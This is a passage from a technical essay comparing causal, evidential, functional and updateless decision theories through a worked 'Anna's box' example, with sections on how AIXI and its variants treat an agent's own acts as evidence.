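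One can also write this step in bits, since recording an event of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. Under S, recording that Anna chose A takes 0.15 bits and recording that she chose B takes 3.32. Under C, these two figures are swapped. The shortest description of her world and her act together is therefore S with A, at 10.15 bits, whereas the two descriptions that include B take 13.15 and 13.32. If S is true, the entire saving from choosing A is in the bits that record her act, so Anna should not conclude that choosing A makes her world simpler. Removing P(a | h) leaves those bits out of the comparison, so that S takes 10 bits and C takes 13 under either act.

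Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, says that if people chose by conditional probability instead, patients would avoid the doctor to lower their chance of being seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to reduce the chance of storms. He thinks causal models have settled the debate about which probabilities to use. They do settle how to calculate P(e | do(a)) once somebody has drawn the graph, but an evidential theorist can accept every arrow and still ask why she should choose by that quantity. She can also use the tickle defence that a patient who already feels ill learns little about her health from making an appointment.

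Correlations alone do not determine the causal graph. The joint probabilities could be exactly the same if choosing A put the prize in the box, in which case a causal agent should choose A. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that causal agents therefore need a model at the second rung of Pearl's causal hierarchy, which covers interventions as well as correlations. Halpern and Piermont (2024) show that if a person's preferences between interventions satisfy certain axioms, we can derive from them a causal model, a utility and a probability for the external factors, such that she always prefers the intervention with the higher expected utility. The arrows in the graph are then part of her view of the world, as her probabilities are.

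In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists is misplaced. They proposed that everybody uses conditional probabilities, but that an agent may condition either on an act or on an intervention that brings the act about. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates the difference with an experiment in which researchers pay people to take something, so that their taking it is no sign of how much they care about their health. Likewise, if something unconnected with Anna's disposition made her choose A, her choice would be no evidence for S. Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, quotes Glymour and Meek's conclusion that the two camps share their normative principles and disagree about a fact, namely whether an intervention occurs when somebody decides.

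That seems too conciliatory. In Anna's example people's choices do come from their dispositions, and a committed causal theorist would choose B even if she were certain that her own choice did too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hitchcock holds that an agent should merely pretend that her act is free of causal influence. Whether she should is a normative question, and it is hard to see how a fact about the causes of her decision could answer it.

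### Managing the news

The main defence of fixed weights is that by choosing A, Anna would only be giving herself good news, since the box was full or empty before she began to think about it. In Lewis's view, a theory that ignores causation recommends an "irrational policy of managing the news" about matters the agent cannot control. Anna would be giving up 10 units to feel more hopeful until tomorrow. A friend who had already looked in the box would want her to choose B whether or not he had seen a prize, and she knows this without asking him.

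Gallow (2020), in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, points out that an act can bring news that things were already good or news that the act itself will make them better. Under his revised causal theory, an agent ignores the first kind of news but takes account of the second. This theory also favours B here. Choosing A would give Anna good news about the box, but under both hypotheses it would leave her 10 units worse off than choosing B.

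### "Why aren't you rich?"

The strongest objection to the causal rule is that it is hard to see how the rule can be rational when people who follow it and choose B end up poorer on average than people who choose A. Imagine 9,000 people in Anna's position, 8,000 of them in worlds where S is true and 1,000 in worlds where C is true. In the S worlds, 7,200 choose A and 800 choose B. In the C worlds, 100 choose A and 900 choose B. So 7,200 of the 7,300 people who choose A get the prize, but only 800 of the 1,700 who choose B do. Those who choose A have 88.6 units on average after paying their 10, and those who choose B have 47.1. Anna would calculate the same values under the evidential rule.

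The causal theorist can reply by comparing the two choices within each world. In every S world, those who choose B have 100 and those who choose A have 90. In every C world, those who choose B have nothing and those who choose A have lost 10. People who choose B are richer than those who choose A in every world, and they do worse overall only because more of them live in C worlds, where there is no prize. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. Pearl mentions a medical version, in which doctors who chose by conditional probability would recommend a drug to men and to women but not to a patient whose sex they did not know. Anna would be making the same kind of mistake if she preferred B in both simple and complex worlds, but A when she did not know which kind she was in.

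An evidential theorist will answer that Anna doesn't know, and that 88.6 is what she should expect to have if she chooses A. Both points are true, and a causal theorist can accept them. They disagree about whether that expectation is a reason to choose A, given that the higher average reflects who chooses A rather than what choosing it does for them.

The objection is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, where a disposition to take one box would cause the predictor to fill the box. Anna could train herself for years to choose A without making S any more likely to be true. Philosophers have not reached a consensus even on Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% of the 931 respondents, mostly philosophers, favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

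Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, defends the causal rule without relying on such puzzles. Suppose a computer works most of the time, and its owner knows nothing about repairs. She reasons that leaving it alone will not affect its chance of working, while any tinkering will lower that chance. Vassend argues that evidential theory cannot accommodate both claims. If the owner gives each act some probability, her overall probability that the computer will work is an average of its probabilities given each act. If the probability given tinkering is below that average, the probability given leaving the computer alone must be above it. A causal agent can accept both claims, because an intervention that changes nothing leaves the probability the same. An evidential agent would also leave the computer alone, but Vassend objects that this agent cannot represent the right reason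 for doing so. That objection will matter less to people who only want the right choice.

### Learning from one's own act

Under the causal rule, the weights are the same for every act Anna is comparing, but once she has chosen, she may update them on her act as she would on any other observation. If she chose A, the odds in favour of S rise from 8:1 to 72:1. If she chose B, they fall to 8:9, which makes C slightly more probable than S. Everitt and colleagues' causal agents do the same, treating their past actions as evidence about the hidden state.

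The updating matters if Anna has another choice to make. Suppose a dealer always comes round in the evening and offers 75 for the sealed box. If Anna has chosen A, she thinks the box is worth about 98.6, and she keeps it. If she has chosen B, she thinks it is worth about 47, and she sells it. Now suppose she foresees this in the morning. If she chooses B, she will sell the box for 75, whichever hypothesis is true. If she chooses A, she will keep the box, which is worth 78.9 after the cost, so she chooses A. She would rather choose B and keep the box, which is worth 88.9 by her morning probabilities, but she knows she will not stick to that plan.

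This is consistent with the earlier result that B is better by 10, because the sale is a causal consequence of choosing B. Still, it is awkward that Anna would pay in the morning to stop herself from making a sale that she will think sensible by the evening. Causal theorists often reply that an agent can choose only her present act, and that a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational.

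An agent might also have evidence about her act before she chooses. Stern calls such choices exotic in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* and shows that they cause trouble for the interventionist method. In his example, a woman got food poisoning after eating lunch and dinner at different restaurants. If she learns that the lunch was safe, she should suspect the dinner more, even though the restaurants are unrelated. Similarly, if a reliable forecaster has told Anna that she will choose A, then S and an intervention are rival explanations of that fact, so her intervening is evidence about S after all. Stern argues that interventionists can still reach the causal verdict in such cases, but only if they change how the agent updates on the forecast and what they mean by a choice.

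### Changing one's mind while deliberating

Anna may also learn something from noticing which way she is leaning. The standard example is the philosopher Andy Egan's story of an assassin deciding whether to shoot a king. In her population, 30% of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they would miss if they fired. The lesion also gives 70% of them the nerve to shoot. People without the lesion never miss, but only 10% of them shoot. Killing the king is worth 10, missing him is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. With the probability of the lesion at 0.3, shooting has a causal value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the causal rule seems to recommend it. But 75% of those who shoot have the lesion, so as soon as the assassin decides to shoot, she should expect to miss, and the value of shooting falls to −5. If she decides not to shoot, her probability of having the lesion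 drops to 12.5%, and she will wish she had decided to shoot.

Egan thinks that shooting is irrational and that the causal rule is therefore wrong. Joyce replies that an agent's present probabilities determine how she should evaluate her acts, but not yet what she should do. Before acting, she should take in all the available evidence about what her acts would cause, including her own inclinations. He uses Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which the agent raises the probability of any act that looks better than her prospects as a whole and lowers the probability of any that looks worse. She then revises her probabilities for the hypotheses, evaluates the acts again, and repeats the process until her probabilities stop changing. The assassin stops when her probability of having the lesion is 1/2. Both acts are then worth 0, and Joyce holds that she may rationally do either.

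How likely she is to shoot at that point depends on which probabilities she keeps fixed on the way. If she treats her leaning as ordinary data and keeps the probability of the lesion given each act fixed, she ends up 60% likely to shoot. If she instead keeps the statistics about how often people with and without the lesion shoot, she ends up 40% likely to shoot. Joyce prefers the second method for this case but admits that he has no principled argument against the first.

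When Anna deliberates in this way about the box, she starts out 81% likely to choose A. Because B is better, she becomes more confident that she will choose it, which is evidence against S. If she treats her leaning as data, the probability of S falls towards 8/17, the value of B falls from 88.9 to 47.1, and the value of A from 78.9 to 37.1. B remains 10 units better at every stage.

Deliberation can change a verdict only if the agent's leaning is evidence about the hypotheses and the better act depends on which hypothesis is true. The assassin's problem meets both conditions, while Anna's original problem meets only the first. The version with the bonus of 15 meets both, because A is better there only when the probability of S is above 2/3. That probability rises to about 0.99 if Anna becomes sure that she will choose A, which makes A look right, and falls to about 0.47 if she becomes sure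 that she will choose B, which makes B look right. Her final decision therefore depends on her initial leaning.

Gallow's revised theory avoids this dependence on the starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and David Barnett have proposed measuring how much better an act is than its alternative, given that the agent does it. In the bonus version, A is better by about 4.8 given that Anna chooses A, and B is better by about 2.9 given that she chooses B, so she should choose A. Without the bonus, A is worse by 10 even given that she chooses it. Jack Spencer objects that the measure sometimes forbids an act that the agent will do and that has better prospects than any other.

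### Common mistakes

The easiest way to get a wrong answer from the causal rule is to use hypotheses whose truth depends partly on the act. Suppose Anna's two hypotheses are "my act fits my world" and "my act doesn't fit my world", where A fits S and B fits C. Before she chooses, the first has a probability of 0.9, with 0.8 from S with A and 0.1 from C with B.

| | Act fits (0.9) | Act doesn't fit (0.1) |
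|---|---|---|
| Act A | 90 | −10 |
| Act B | 0 | 100 |

If she holds these weights fixed, A is worth 80 and B is worth 10, so the causal rule appears to favour A. But whether her act fits her world depends partly on her act. It would fit with probability 8/9 if she chose A and 1/9 if she chose B. With these probabilities as the weights, A is again worth 78.9 and B 88.9. The encyclopedia makes the same point about Newcomb's problem, where one can sort the states into "right prediction" and "wrong prediction".

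In the extreme case, the hypotheses are programs that generate the whole of history, including what Anna does. A program that has her choose A gives no payoff for choosing B, so u(a, h) is undefined for half the table. She has to separate the part of the program that describes the world from the part that describes her choice, and treat the choice as an input. (Under determinism this is harder, because the laws and the past already settle what she does.)

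Another mistake is to hold the initial 2^-n weights fixed. Anna should first update them on everything she has observed, then hold the updated weights fixed while she compares her acts. For instance, if she has seen two neighbours choose B, each observation divides the odds in favour of S by nine. The odds are then about ten to one for C, although C is still the longer hypothesis. In the bonus version, this is enough to make B the better choice.

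## Calculating with the evidential rule: when an action is evidence for a simpler hypothesis

An evidential agent in Anna's position calculates how probable S would be if she learned that she had chosen A, and does the same for B. She uses the prior probability of 8/9 for S and the rates of 90% and 10% for choosing A.

P(S | A) = (8/9 × 0.9) / (8/9 × 0.9 + 1/9 × 0.1) = 7.2/7.3 = 0.986

P(S | B) = (8/9 × 0.1) / (8/9 × 0.1 + 1/9 × 0.9) = 0.8/1.7 = 0.471

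She uses the first figure to value A and the second to value B.

E(A) = 0.986 × 90 + 0.014 × (−10) = 88.6

E(B) = 0.471 × 100 + 0.529 × 0 = 47.1

So she chooses A. The payoffs are the ones she used under the causal rule, where B was better by 10, and only the weights have changed. The difference between the two acts is

E(A) − E(B) = 100 × [P(S | A) − P(S | B)] − 10

Under the evidential rule, the bracketed term is 0.516, so the good news from choosing A is worth 51.6 units, and she loses 10 units by choosing it. Under the causal rule, the term is zero and only the loss of 10 units remains.

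Neither act changes the description lengths, but each multiplies the odds in favor of one hypothesis by nine, as much as shortening that hypothesis by about 3.17 bits would. S is only three bits shorter than C, so choosing B makes C slightly more probable than S.

A much weaker correlation would also lead her to choose A, because the bracket only has to exceed 0.1. It would if people chose A 63% of the time in S worlds and 37% in C worlds. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about Newcomb's problem, where an evidential agent takes one box even if the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time. They think problems with this structure are fairly common, since employers try to predict whether employees are trustworthy and parents try to predict what their children will do.

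The verdict also depends on the universal machine, which was not true under the causal rule. Anna would still choose A if C were six bits longer than S, but if it were seven bits longer she would choose B, because she would be so confident of S that neither act could change its probability by much.

### The tickle defence

The tickle defence from the smoking lesion case would also apply to Anna if she could feel which way she was inclined, but in the original set-up she can't.

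Suppose the disposition works entirely through an inclination that people can feel. In S worlds, 17 people in 18 feel inclined towards A, and in C worlds one in 18 does. Everybody acts against their inclination one time in 20, for reasons unrelated to which hypothesis is true. People then choose A 90% of the time in S worlds and 10% of the time in C worlds, as before.

| What Anna knows | Probability of S | Value of A | Value of B |
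|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her inclination | 0.986 given A, 0.471 given B | 88.6 | 47.1 |
| She is inclined towards A | 0.993 given either act | 89.3 | 99.3 |
| She is inclined towards B | 0.320 given either act | 22.0 | 32.0 |

Once she knows her inclination, B is better by 10 whichever it is, and the evidential agent agrees with the causal one. The inclination is still strong evidence about the hypotheses, but she has that evidence before she acts. Her act can add only whether she followed her inclination, which by assumption has nothing to do with S or C.

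This assumption has to hold almost exactly. Suppose Anna is inclined towards B, so that S has a probability of 0.32, and suppose people with this inclination choose A anyway 10% of the time in S worlds but only 5% in C worlds. Choosing A would then raise the probability of S to 0.485, and choosing B would lower it to 0.308. A is worth 38.5 and B 30.8, so she chooses A again. Few people know their own motives well enough to rule out a difference of this size.

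Even where the defence works, it only shows that evidential agents would behave like causal ones. It therefore helps someone who wants to keep the evidential rule but finds A absurd, and does not help someone who thinks A is the right choice. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent would take both boxes if the predictor relied only on an inclination that the agent could feel.

### Improbable acts

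An evidential agent has no reason to avoid an act just because it is improbable or hard to describe. The worlds in which she performs it have little weight, but the evidential formula corrects for this by dividing by the probability of the act. Suppose Anna has to sign a form in black or blue ink and will be at 100 units of utility whichever she uses. She is 99% sure that she will use black, so the worlds in which she uses black have a total weight of 0.99 and the others have 0.01. Adding up weight times utility gives 99 for black and 1 for blue. Dividing 99 by 0.99 and 1 by 0.01 gives 100 in both cases, so she is indifferent.

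The undivided sum is also defective because it depends on where the utility scale has its zero. If both inks left her with a utility of −100, the sum would be −99 for black and −1 for blue, and she would have to prefer blue, the improbable act.

In the running example, the undivided sum happens to give the right evidential verdict, with 71.9 for A and 8.9 for B, but most of that difference comes from Anna being 81% likely to choose A. Suppose instead that people chose A 90% of the time in both kinds of world. The act would no longer be evidence of anything, and B would be better by 10 under both the causal and the evidential rule, but the undivided sum would still favour A, by 71.0 to 8.9.

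An agent can make the same mistake with the total number of bits needed to record a hypothesis and an act together. An evidential agent should compare the totals for different hypotheses only when the act is the same. Given A, the total for S is 6.17 bits shorter than the total for C, and given B it is 0.17 bits longer. If Anna chose an act that took twenty more bits to describe under each hypothesis, both totals would rise by twenty and the odds between S and C would stay the same.

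### Sequences of choices

When an agent has several choices to make, she can treat only her next act as evidence, or also the acts she plans for later. Everitt and colleagues study agents who alternate between acting and receiving a percept, meaning whatever they observe next, including any reward. The value of an act a is

V(a) = Σ P(e | …) × (u(e) + V(e))

where the sum is over the next percept e, and V(e) is the value of carrying on after e. Their three rules differ in what replaces the dots. All three condition on past acts and percepts. The causal rule adds an intervention that sets the next act to a. The action-evidential rule conditions on a as well, and the policy-evidential rule conditions on a together with the agent's whole plan for the rest of her life, including what she would do after percepts that may never come. The causal rule has no separate policy version, because an intervention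 on later acts provides no evidence about the next percept. Under all three rules, the agent considers only plans that she would still want to follow at each later step.

The main illustration involves a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and then makes them ill. An agent has it with probability 1/2. He can pay a doctor 4 units for a guaranteed cure, or stay at home. If he stays at home and is healthy, he will meet a kitten. If he is infected, he will meet one only 20% of the time and will otherwise just fall ill. Infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time. Petting it is worth 1, and falling ill is worth −10.

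Suppose he has stayed at home and met the kitten. The probability that he is infected is then 1/6. Petting the kitten would raise it to 4/9, and leaving it alone would lower it to 1/21. Both kinds of evidential agent therefore value petting at about −3.4 and not petting at about −0.5, so they leave the kitten alone. A causal agent uses 1/6 for both acts, so he values petting more by 1 and pets the kitten.

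At the first choice, an action-evidential agent thinks that if he stays at home he has a 40% chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten. Staying at home is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48), or about −4.3, and he pays the doctor. The causal agent also pays, because staying at home is worth about −4.4 to him. The policy-evidential agent has already conditioned on not petting a kitten if he meets one. Everitt and colleagues calculate that this lowers the chance of falling ill without meeting one from 2/5 to 10/31. Staying at home is then worth about −3.5, so he doesn't see the doctor.

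That last result depends on the model's arbitrary requirement that the agent act at every step. An agent who has fallen ill without meeting a kitten still has to choose between two idle acts, each with a probability of 1/2. His plan specifies one of them, so conditioning on the plan halves the weight of that branch. If he had only one possible act at that point, his chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten would be 20/41, staying at home would be worth −5.1, and he would see the doctor too.

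Everitt and colleagues discuss a related worry that a policy-evidential agent could make rain less probable by planning to do something very improbable if it rained. They answer that most such plans fail because the agent would no longer want to carry them out once it was raining. But the idle acts are equally good, so the agent has no reason to abandon the plan. Dividing by the probability of the plan does not help, because the improbable act is in only some of the histories that fit the plan.

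In Anna's problem, the two evidential rules lead to different choices even without idle acts. Suppose she can discover her inclination before she chooses, without giving anything up, and that looking is not itself evidence about S. She knows that she will choose B once she has looked. If she follows the action-evidential rule, she values looking at 88.9 and choosing A without looking at 88.6, so she looks. If she follows the policy-evidential rule, planning to choose B whatever she finds is as bad a sign as choosing B, so she values that plan at only 47.1 and chooses A without looking.

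Action-evidential agents also sometimes refuse free information, which seems odd. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look inside the opaque box first, both kinds of evidential agent decline to look, because they know they would take both boxes after seeing the contents.

A causal agent's choice can also depend on how the possibilities are divided into hypotheses. Suppose Anna replaces S and C with a single hypothesis, on which the box holds a prize with probability 0.986 if she chooses A and 0.471 if she chooses B. This doesn't change the probability of anything she can observe, so an evidential agent still chooses A. A causal agent now chooses A too, because there are no longer two hypotheses whose weights it must hold fixed. Everitt and colleagues say there is no general principle for deciding what to treat as a hidden state and what to treat as chance. This is a serious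 gap for anyone who wants to apply the causal rule to a universal prior, because the whole weighted sum can always be treated as a single forecast.

### Why AIXI learns nothing from its acts

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, combines the universal prior with planning. It considers every program that could be its environment and chooses the acts that maximize its expected total reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes how an environment program computes percepts when a universal machine runs it on the agent's acts. The weight of a sequence of percepts e, given a sequence of acts a, is

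Σ 2^-length(p), summed over every program p that prints e when it receives a as input

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents this sum as an extension of Solomonoff's prior to include actions. The programs read the acts but don't predict them, so a program that fits AIXI's experience so far still fits after AIXI's next act. Only the percept that follows can rule it out. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison of AIXI to a video game player, who presses the buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him.

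If Anna reasoned this way, S and C would be two programs that read her choice and print her payoff. Neither program would include the 90% or the 10%, so she would choose B.

She would not learn anything from her choice either, unlike the causal agents of Everitt and colleagues. After choosing B, she would still value the box at 88.9 and refuse the dealer's offer of 75, whereas a causal Anna would sell. She therefore has no need to pay 10 in the morning to stop herself from selling. But she turns down 75 even though fewer than half of the people who chose as she did have a prize in their box.

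Predicting one's own acts does not by itself make them evidence about the world. Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI, has one set of weights for environments and another for the policies it might be following. It treats its policy and its environment as independent, so its acts change only the weights on policies. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) reports that Self-AIXI eventually achieves the same value as AIXI under suitable assumptions, including that the agent's actual policy is among those it considers.

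### One prior over acts and percepts

For an act to be evidence about the environment, the same hypotheses have to predict both. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent of this kind, which they call joint AIXI. It applies the universal prior to the whole alternating sequence of acts and percepts. When it considers an act a, the weight of a hypothesis h is

w(h | past, a) = w(h) × h(past, a) / Σ w(g) × g(past, a)

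where w(h) is the starting weight, h(past, a) is the probability that h gave to the history so far followed by a, and the sum is over all hypotheses g. For Anna's first choice, this is the calculation that gave 0.986 and 0.471. Wyeth and Hutter describe the result as a kind of action-evidential decision theory, since hypotheses that predict the agent's acts gain weight.

The usual guarantee that a universal prior's forecasts converge on the truth does not apply here, because joint AIXI's own behaviour is too hard to compute to be among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, where an adversary chooses the acts. They prove that for some sequences of acts, the joint prior never learns to predict reliably an environment that repeats each act back as the next percept. AIXI's own prior learns this environment whatever the acts are. The joint prior can fail because some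 programs stop printing, so the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. If one rescales them to add up to one, the joint prior learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even when an adversary chooses the acts.

Despite these results, joint AIXI might not fail in practice, because it might never choose the acts that cause the problem. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it behaves well in reasonable environments. They also describe another mixture, which combines only the environment half of each hypothesis and updates the weights on percepts alone. Applied to S and C, this mixture would give Anna the causal verdict. So a reasoner can have hypotheses that predict her acts without treating those acts as evidence.

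Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a more general theory, in which each hypothesis is a "universe" that includes the agent's policy as well as its environment. They explicitly adopt the action-evidential rule of Everitt and colleagues, partly because it allows an agent to cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for interventions. They measure how far a prior links a policy to an environment by

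log [ w(universe) / (w(policy) × w(environment)) ]

If this measure is zero for every universe, the beliefs are "decoupled", and the agent then provably behaves exactly like one that treats its policy as separate from the world. Anna's prior is not decoupled, because the disposition towards A always goes with S. The measure is 0.17 bits for S and 3.17 bits for C. If she kept the same probabilities for the two dispositions and the two environments but treated disposition and environment as independent, the box would hold a prize with probability 8/9 given either act, and she would choose B.

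In Anna's case, the link comes from statistics about how people choose. But according to Meulemans and colleagues, a simplicity prior over universes always contains such links, because universes with similar agents are shorter to describe. Suppose Anna's way of deciding takes 100 bits to specify. Describing a universe where her neighbour decides in the same way takes only a few more bits. Describing one where he follows a particular unrelated 100-bit procedure takes about 100 more bits, but there are up to 2^100 such procedures, so their combined weight may be similar to that of the matching case. If their procedures were independent, an exact match would have a probability of about 2^-100. The simplicity prior makes a match a serious possibility, so Anna's choice is evidence about her neighbour's even if she has never observed either of them choose.

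They argue that coupled beliefs also give better predictions, and prove that a coupled prior's average loss is never greater than its decoupled counterpart's. However, they weight that average by the coupled prior itself, and no other forecaster could do better under that weighting. The theorem does not show that the links in a simplicity prior match those in the actual world. They also acknowledge that a prior can link policies to environments for reasons unrelated to any similarity between agents, and that a strongly coupled prior sometimes gives the same forecasts as a decoupled one.

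In their main convergence theorem, Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's forecasts will almost surely approach the truth if its prior gives some weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself. A prior over ordinary programs cannot meet this condition, because an agent that plans with a universal prior is harder to compute than the programs in that prior. They therefore give the programs access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no computer can settle. One version answers questions about the forecasts of the same mixture that contains the programs using the oracle. They prove that such an oracle can exist without contradiction, but agents that rely on it can look only a fixed number of steps ahead and must all share the same prior. An older kind, the reflective oracle, avoids both restrictions but assigns arbitrary outputs to programs that never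 finish.

Like anyone who follows the evidential rule, the agent must also give every act some probability. Even then, the theorem covers only forecasts made after acts the agent actually takes. Meulemans and colleagues say that their agents act as if their choices decided which universe they live in, and "end up living" in one with high rewards. But suppose Anna faced a new box of this kind every day and always chose A. She would learn how often the boxes held a prize when she chose A, but she would never test her forecast for B. The theorem does not guarantee that this forecast is right, so she might give up 10 units a day to avoid bad news that choosing B would not have brought.

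## Calculating with the functional rule: when a logical dependence counts

A functional agent in Anna's position has to know how the prize came to be in the box, not just the statistics about who finds one. If whoever filled the box had first run a computation that gives the same answer as her decision, she counts the link between her choice and the prize. She ignores that link if people in worlds with prizes merely tend to share a disposition.

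### The procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares present the rule as something a machine could in principle carry out. It has five steps.

1. Identify the agent's decision function.
2. Find every place in her model of the world where something computes that function. Her own head is one, and a copy of her or an accurate model of her may be others.
3. Suppose that the function outputs a particular act, and enter that output in all those places.
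4. Recompute whatever depends on the output, and leave everything else as it was.
5. Do the same for each of the other acts, and choose the one with the highest expected utility.

The third and fourth steps work like an intervention on a causal graph. A causal agent sets the variable for her physical act, while a functional agent sets a variable for the output of a mathematical function. Arrows run from that variable to her act and to anything else that computes the function. Ordinary causal effects still count: if someone copies down what a calculator displays, her notes depend causally on the display, and they would also be different if the sum had a different answer.

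The model has to contain a variable for the output of the function the agent is computing. She can include this variable without circularity because she can refer to the output without knowing it, just as one can write "6288 + 1048" before doing the sum.

### Two copies of one program

The clearest case is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a deterministic program. Suppose the copies run on separate computers, receive identical inputs and must each cooperate or defect. They can't communicate, and each acts only to get money for itself. Each copy faces these payoffs, with the amounts taken from Yudkowsky and Soares.

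| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the probability that the other copy cooperates. Under the causal rule, cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so the program defects. The other copy does the same, and each gets $1,000. Under the functional rule, the program chooses the output of the decision function that both copies run. If the output is "cooperate", both copies cooperate and each gets $1,000,000. If it is "defect", each gets $1,000. The program therefore cooperates. An evidential agent would cooperate too, because its own cooperation would be conclusive evidence that the other copy cooperates.

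The payoffs of $0 and $1,001,000 belong to outcomes that can't happen, because a deterministic program doesn't give two outputs on the same input. A causal agent uses them anyway. If p is 0.01, it values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000, although it can work out that cooperators in its position always get $1,000,000 and defectors always get $1,000. A causal theorist will answer that these values are meant to compare what each act would bring about and don't have to forecast what the agent will receive. That answer is consistent but uncomfortable here, because no possible run of the two programs matches the comparison.

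In a deterministic world, every decision is already settled, including decisions about ordinary causal effects. If an agent can still sensibly deliberate about those effects, then a program can't be said to have no choice merely because its code and inputs settle its output, and that fact alone is no reason to leave the other copy out.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends defection in a version with prison sentences, but grants that people who cooperate with their twins fare better. He points out that if each copy cared as much about the other's money as about its own, cooperating would be better even under the causal rule, whatever the other did. This may explain why evolution produced cooperative creatures, but the program in the example is assumed to care only about its own money.

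The copies don't have to be perfect. If random faults make the other copy's act differ from the function's output with probability 1 − r, cooperating is worth r × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000. Cooperating is better whenever r is above 0.5005. It is much less clear how to treat a program that works differently but usually reaches similar conclusions, because the procedure doesn't specify how similar two computations must be to count as the same function.

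### World programs that keep their weights

In 2009 Wei Dai proposed a closely related theory, now known as updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai's agent is a program with access to its own source code. It receives an input x, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. It cares about a list of world programs, some of which run its decision function f as a subroutine. In the simplest case, what it wants to happen in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, and the value of an output a is

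V(a) = Σ w(p) u(p ; f(x) = a)

where w(p) is the weight of world program p, and u is the utility of how p runs if f returns a on input x. The weights are the same for every output. Only what happens inside the programs varies.

Dai distinguishes two ways the output of f can make a difference to a world program. If the program calls f directly, the output has "computational consequences" for how the program runs. If it instead calls a different subroutine that always gives the same answer as f, or one that returns only the first bit of that answer, the output has "logical consequences" for the program.

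The agent also keeps its original weights when it makes an observation. It doesn't have to eliminate the programs that conflict with what it has seen, because a program that never runs f on x, and doesn't depend on its output there in any other way, adds the same amount to the value of every output. In one of Dai's examples, the agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red balls and five white ones. To get the best average logarithmic score over all possible orders, it should report the share of red balls among those left. Its prediction for red therefore starts at 1/2 and falls to 4/9 after a red ball, just as if it had updated.

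The same thing happens in Anna's problem with the bonus, where A is better by 5 if S is true and worse by 10 if C is true. Suppose she has seen two neighbours choose B, which happens 1% of the time in S worlds and 81% of the time in C worlds. An updateless Anna still gives S a weight of 8/9. Choosing A after this observation would gain about 0.04 through the S program (8/9 × 0.01 × 5) and lose 0.9 through the C program (1/9 × 0.81 × 10). So she chooses B, as she would if she had updated.

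An updateless agent and an updating agent act differently when the agent's output on one input affects the outcome in a world where it never receives that input. In counterfactual mugging, an agent has $100 and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it forecasts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the forecast is always right, an agent that would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse has $100 either way. Dai's agent therefore pays even when it knows the coin landed heads, whereas an agent that had updated on heads would keep the money.

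Functional agents respond to observations in a similar way. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a Newcomb problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the larger one only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind when she sees both boxes full. Causal and evidential agents who see two full boxes take both. A functional agent considers what her function outputs on the input "both boxes full". Assuming that she takes both boxes whenever the larger one is empty, she expects $990,010 if the output is "one box" and $11,000 if it is "both". So she leaves the $1,000, although she can see that taking it would make her richer.

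Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal and evidential agents would bind themselves in advance to do the same if they could, and that a good rule should not recommend its own replacement. Some causal theorists accept that their rule does this and see nothing irrational in it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the related question of when agents that maximize expected utility will keep their properties over time. They consider several versions of updateless theory and sketch some basic positive results.

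Dai later changed the theory so that the agent chooses a complete plan, with an output for every possible input. The reason was a coordination problem. Somebody copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each $10 if they choose different options from a pair. A copy that thinks only about its own input has no good way to decide which option to take, but the plan "take the first option if my number is 1, and otherwise the second" always works. In the formula that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives for this version, the expected utility of a plan g is

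EU(g) = Σ M(g, E) U(E)

where E is a way the world programs might run, U(E) is its utility, and M(g, E) is the probability that they run that way if the agent follows g. The agent finds the best plan without looking at its input, and then looks up what the plan prescribes. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their rule that ranks plans, although they use single acts in their examples.

### Two versions of Anna's box

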